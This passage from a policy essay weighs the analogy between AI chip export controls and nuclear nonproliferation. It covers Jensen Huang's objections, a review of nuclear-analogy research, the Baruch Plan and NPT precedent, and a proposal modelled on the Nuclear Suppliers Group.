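Jensen Huang of Nvidia has called Amodei's comparison "lunacy" and "a lousy analogy", according to NDTV. He also argued that chips differ from enriched uranium because China can eventually make its own chips, dev.ua reported. This distinction is weak, since Kemp found that most countries could eventually make centrifuges too. Huang's argument also doesn't settle whether a supplier should sell in the meantime. His claim that China already has abundant computing is hard to reconcile with the shortage there.

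Scholars have made more substantial objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology. They point out that AI has many uses, that private companies lead its development, that software is hard to monitor and that governments disagree about the risks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and replies that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. This is a fair defence of the research, but it does not support the argument that a chip suppliers' group would work because the nuclear one did.

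A study in her review, by Boudreaux and colleagues, contrasts the NPT with the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected that plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only after both superpowers could destroy each other and saw a common interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. If AI follows that pattern, China is unlikely to accept limits while it is behind, and chip controls that keep it behind may postpone an agreement.

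The nuclear precedent is more convincing when the aim is to keep advanced chips from terrorists or small hostile states. For this purpose, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium" and cites the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a model. Washington and Beijing could both want such a rule, and the targets would lack the engineers and domestic market that make it hard to deny chips to China.
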